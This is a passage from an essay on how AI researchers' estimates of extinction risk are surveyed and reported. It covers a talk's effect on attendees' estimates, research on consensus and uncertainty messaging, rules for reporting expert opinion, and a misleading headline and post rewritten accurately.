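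About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

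| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, and the people who knew least changed theirs the most. They may have had the most to learn, or been the least able to spot weak points in the argument. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. The general pattern fits Severin Field's experiment, in which short texts barely changed AI researchers' views.

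The study had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour hearing about a danger may feel they ought to report a higher number. Participants also became more confident in their answers, but that doesn't show the answers became more accurate.

The audience was unusual too, because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The event shows that a talk can change the views of interested people who know little about the subject, but the effect on the much larger public that would never attend could be quite different.

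### Telling people what experts think

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people's views change when they are told how AI researchers answered the question about extinction, or how much those researchers disagree. The closest work on AI concerns its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement made participants see more agreement. That in turn gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope, and increased their support for AI research.

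People may also start with a wrong idea of what researchers believe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to guess the probability AI researchers would give to an AI system with subjective experience existing by 2034. Their average guess was 48%, but the researchers' median was 25%. If the public also overestimates researchers' concern about extinction, accurate reporting could make some people less worried.

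There is much more research on climate change. In many experiments, researchers have told people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. According to PsyPost, messages like this can improve people's understanding and increase support for action. One explanation, the "gateway belief model", is that learning that experts agree makes people more likely to accept the claim, and then to worry about climate change and support policies to address it.

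People also judge experts by how much they agree with each other. *Learning from and about scientists*, a 2024 experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans, examined how information about consensus affects scientists' credibility. Someone who hears that nearly all scientists agree might conclude that the scientists are skilled and have found the truth, or that they are biased.

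These results can't simply be applied to AI, because climate scientists agree almost unanimously about something that is already happening, while AI researchers give widely different probabilities for something that may never happen. "Half of researchers put the risk at 5% or more" does not describe a consensus, though it may sound like one. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* also reports that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists mainly because they worry about the unintended consequences of AI research.

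Readers can also interpret disagreement among experts differently. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that AI experts are divided and takes this as a sign that the field is at an early stage, like alchemy. A sceptic could take the same division as a sign that the evidence of danger is poor. The climate studies suggest that information about expert opinion on AI would influence people's views, but they don't show in which direction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see the median, the median with the spread, or no figure.

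### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Journalists may leave out an expert's doubts because they fear that readers will trust the story less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether readers do in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, published in 2020. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were.

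People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range. This is a reason to report the 2024 AI Impacts result as "a median of 10%, with half of the answers between 1% and 25%" rather than "about 10%, but experts aren't sure".

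The facts in those experiments were mostly measured quantities, for which a range shows how precise the measurement is. A range of researchers' answers shows how much they disagree, which readers may find more troubling. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that honesty about uncertainty will drive readers away.

### Rules for reporting expert opinion

These rules would prevent most of the common mistakes:

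- Link to the primary source, not to another account of it, because mistakes pass from one account to the next, as happened with the forecasting tournament's 3% figure.
- Quote the question, or at least the outcome it names. Neither The Express Tribune nor The Blaze quotes Politico's full question in its text, so their readers can't check exactly what people were judging.
- Say how many people answered that particular question, and what proportion of those invited took part. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, so for its polls the useful detail is how it chose and weighted them.
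- Show the spread. A median alone suggests an agreement that may not exist. If there is room for only one more number, the share who gave 10% or more is a good choice.
- Keep the time limit and the conditions. Readers can't guess them, and they can change a probability several times over. When space is short, cut the adjectives first.
- Disclose who paid for the work and who employs the people quoted, including those on your own side. Readers of the Harvard study should know that Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.
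- Correct an error where it spread. A note at the bottom of an article won't reach people who saw only the post that linked to it, so the correction should also appear as a reply to the post. Others went on repeating the claim about "half of AI researchers" after Melanie Mitchell had corrected it on her blog.

### One result, rewritten

The table shows a headline and a post about the general version of the 2023 AI Impacts question, each with a rewrite. The original headline is from Gizmodo, and the original post is an invented but typical example.

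| | Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction | Half of Surveyed Researchers See 5%+ Risk AI Destroys or Disempowers Humanity |
| Post | 2,778 AI scientists have calculated a 5% chance that AI will kill every one of us this century. You wouldn't board a plane with those odds. So why are we letting a handful of companies fly it? | In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI ever causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Median: 5%. Nine in ten answered 0–70%. About 15% of those invited took part. Questions and data linked below. |

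Both headlines have 12 words, and both posts have 37. The new headline no longer presents the median as a joint estimate, and it restores the missing part of the outcome. There was no room to say that the disempowerment would be permanent or that the question had no deadline, so the article's first sentence should include both points.

The original post has more mistakes. Not all 2,778 respondents saw the question, nobody calculated anything, and this version of the question did not mention a century. The new post fixes these but loses the comparison with a plane, which was the most persuasive part. A campaigner could still make that comparison in a second post, where readers would recognise it as an argument and not as part of the survey.

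### Whether to lead with the most alarming figure

Some people think advocates should lead with the frightening possibility because it is what makes the subject so important. *Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. On this view, an advocate who mentions only job losses because they sound more reasonable is hiding the main reason for concern. Hoes and Gilardi's results also weaken the objection that such warnings make people forget about present harms.

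*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The researchers tested messages with 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they have practical experience but also a professional interest in which strategy wins. In The Argument's poll, far more voters considered extinction likely than ranked AI among their top issues. This fits the paper's argument but doesn't show that other messages would do better.

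Even if alarming figures did move people, choosing a figure because it is alarming could mislead them. In the 2023 survey, the highest mean on any of the extinction questions was 19.4%, for loss of control. An advocate who cited only that number would be quoting it accurately, but most readers would assume it was the usual summary of the survey. An opponent could reply with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is also a real result. The audience would then have two figures, one about 50 times the other, and no way to tell that they came from different people answering different questions.

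Advocates can avoid this by choosing a summary before they see the results and reporting it even if it is less dramatic than they hoped. They can still open with extinction. A campaigner might say, "Half of the researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, and I think that is far too high." Someone who disagrees can then argue about how much risk is acceptable without disputing the number.
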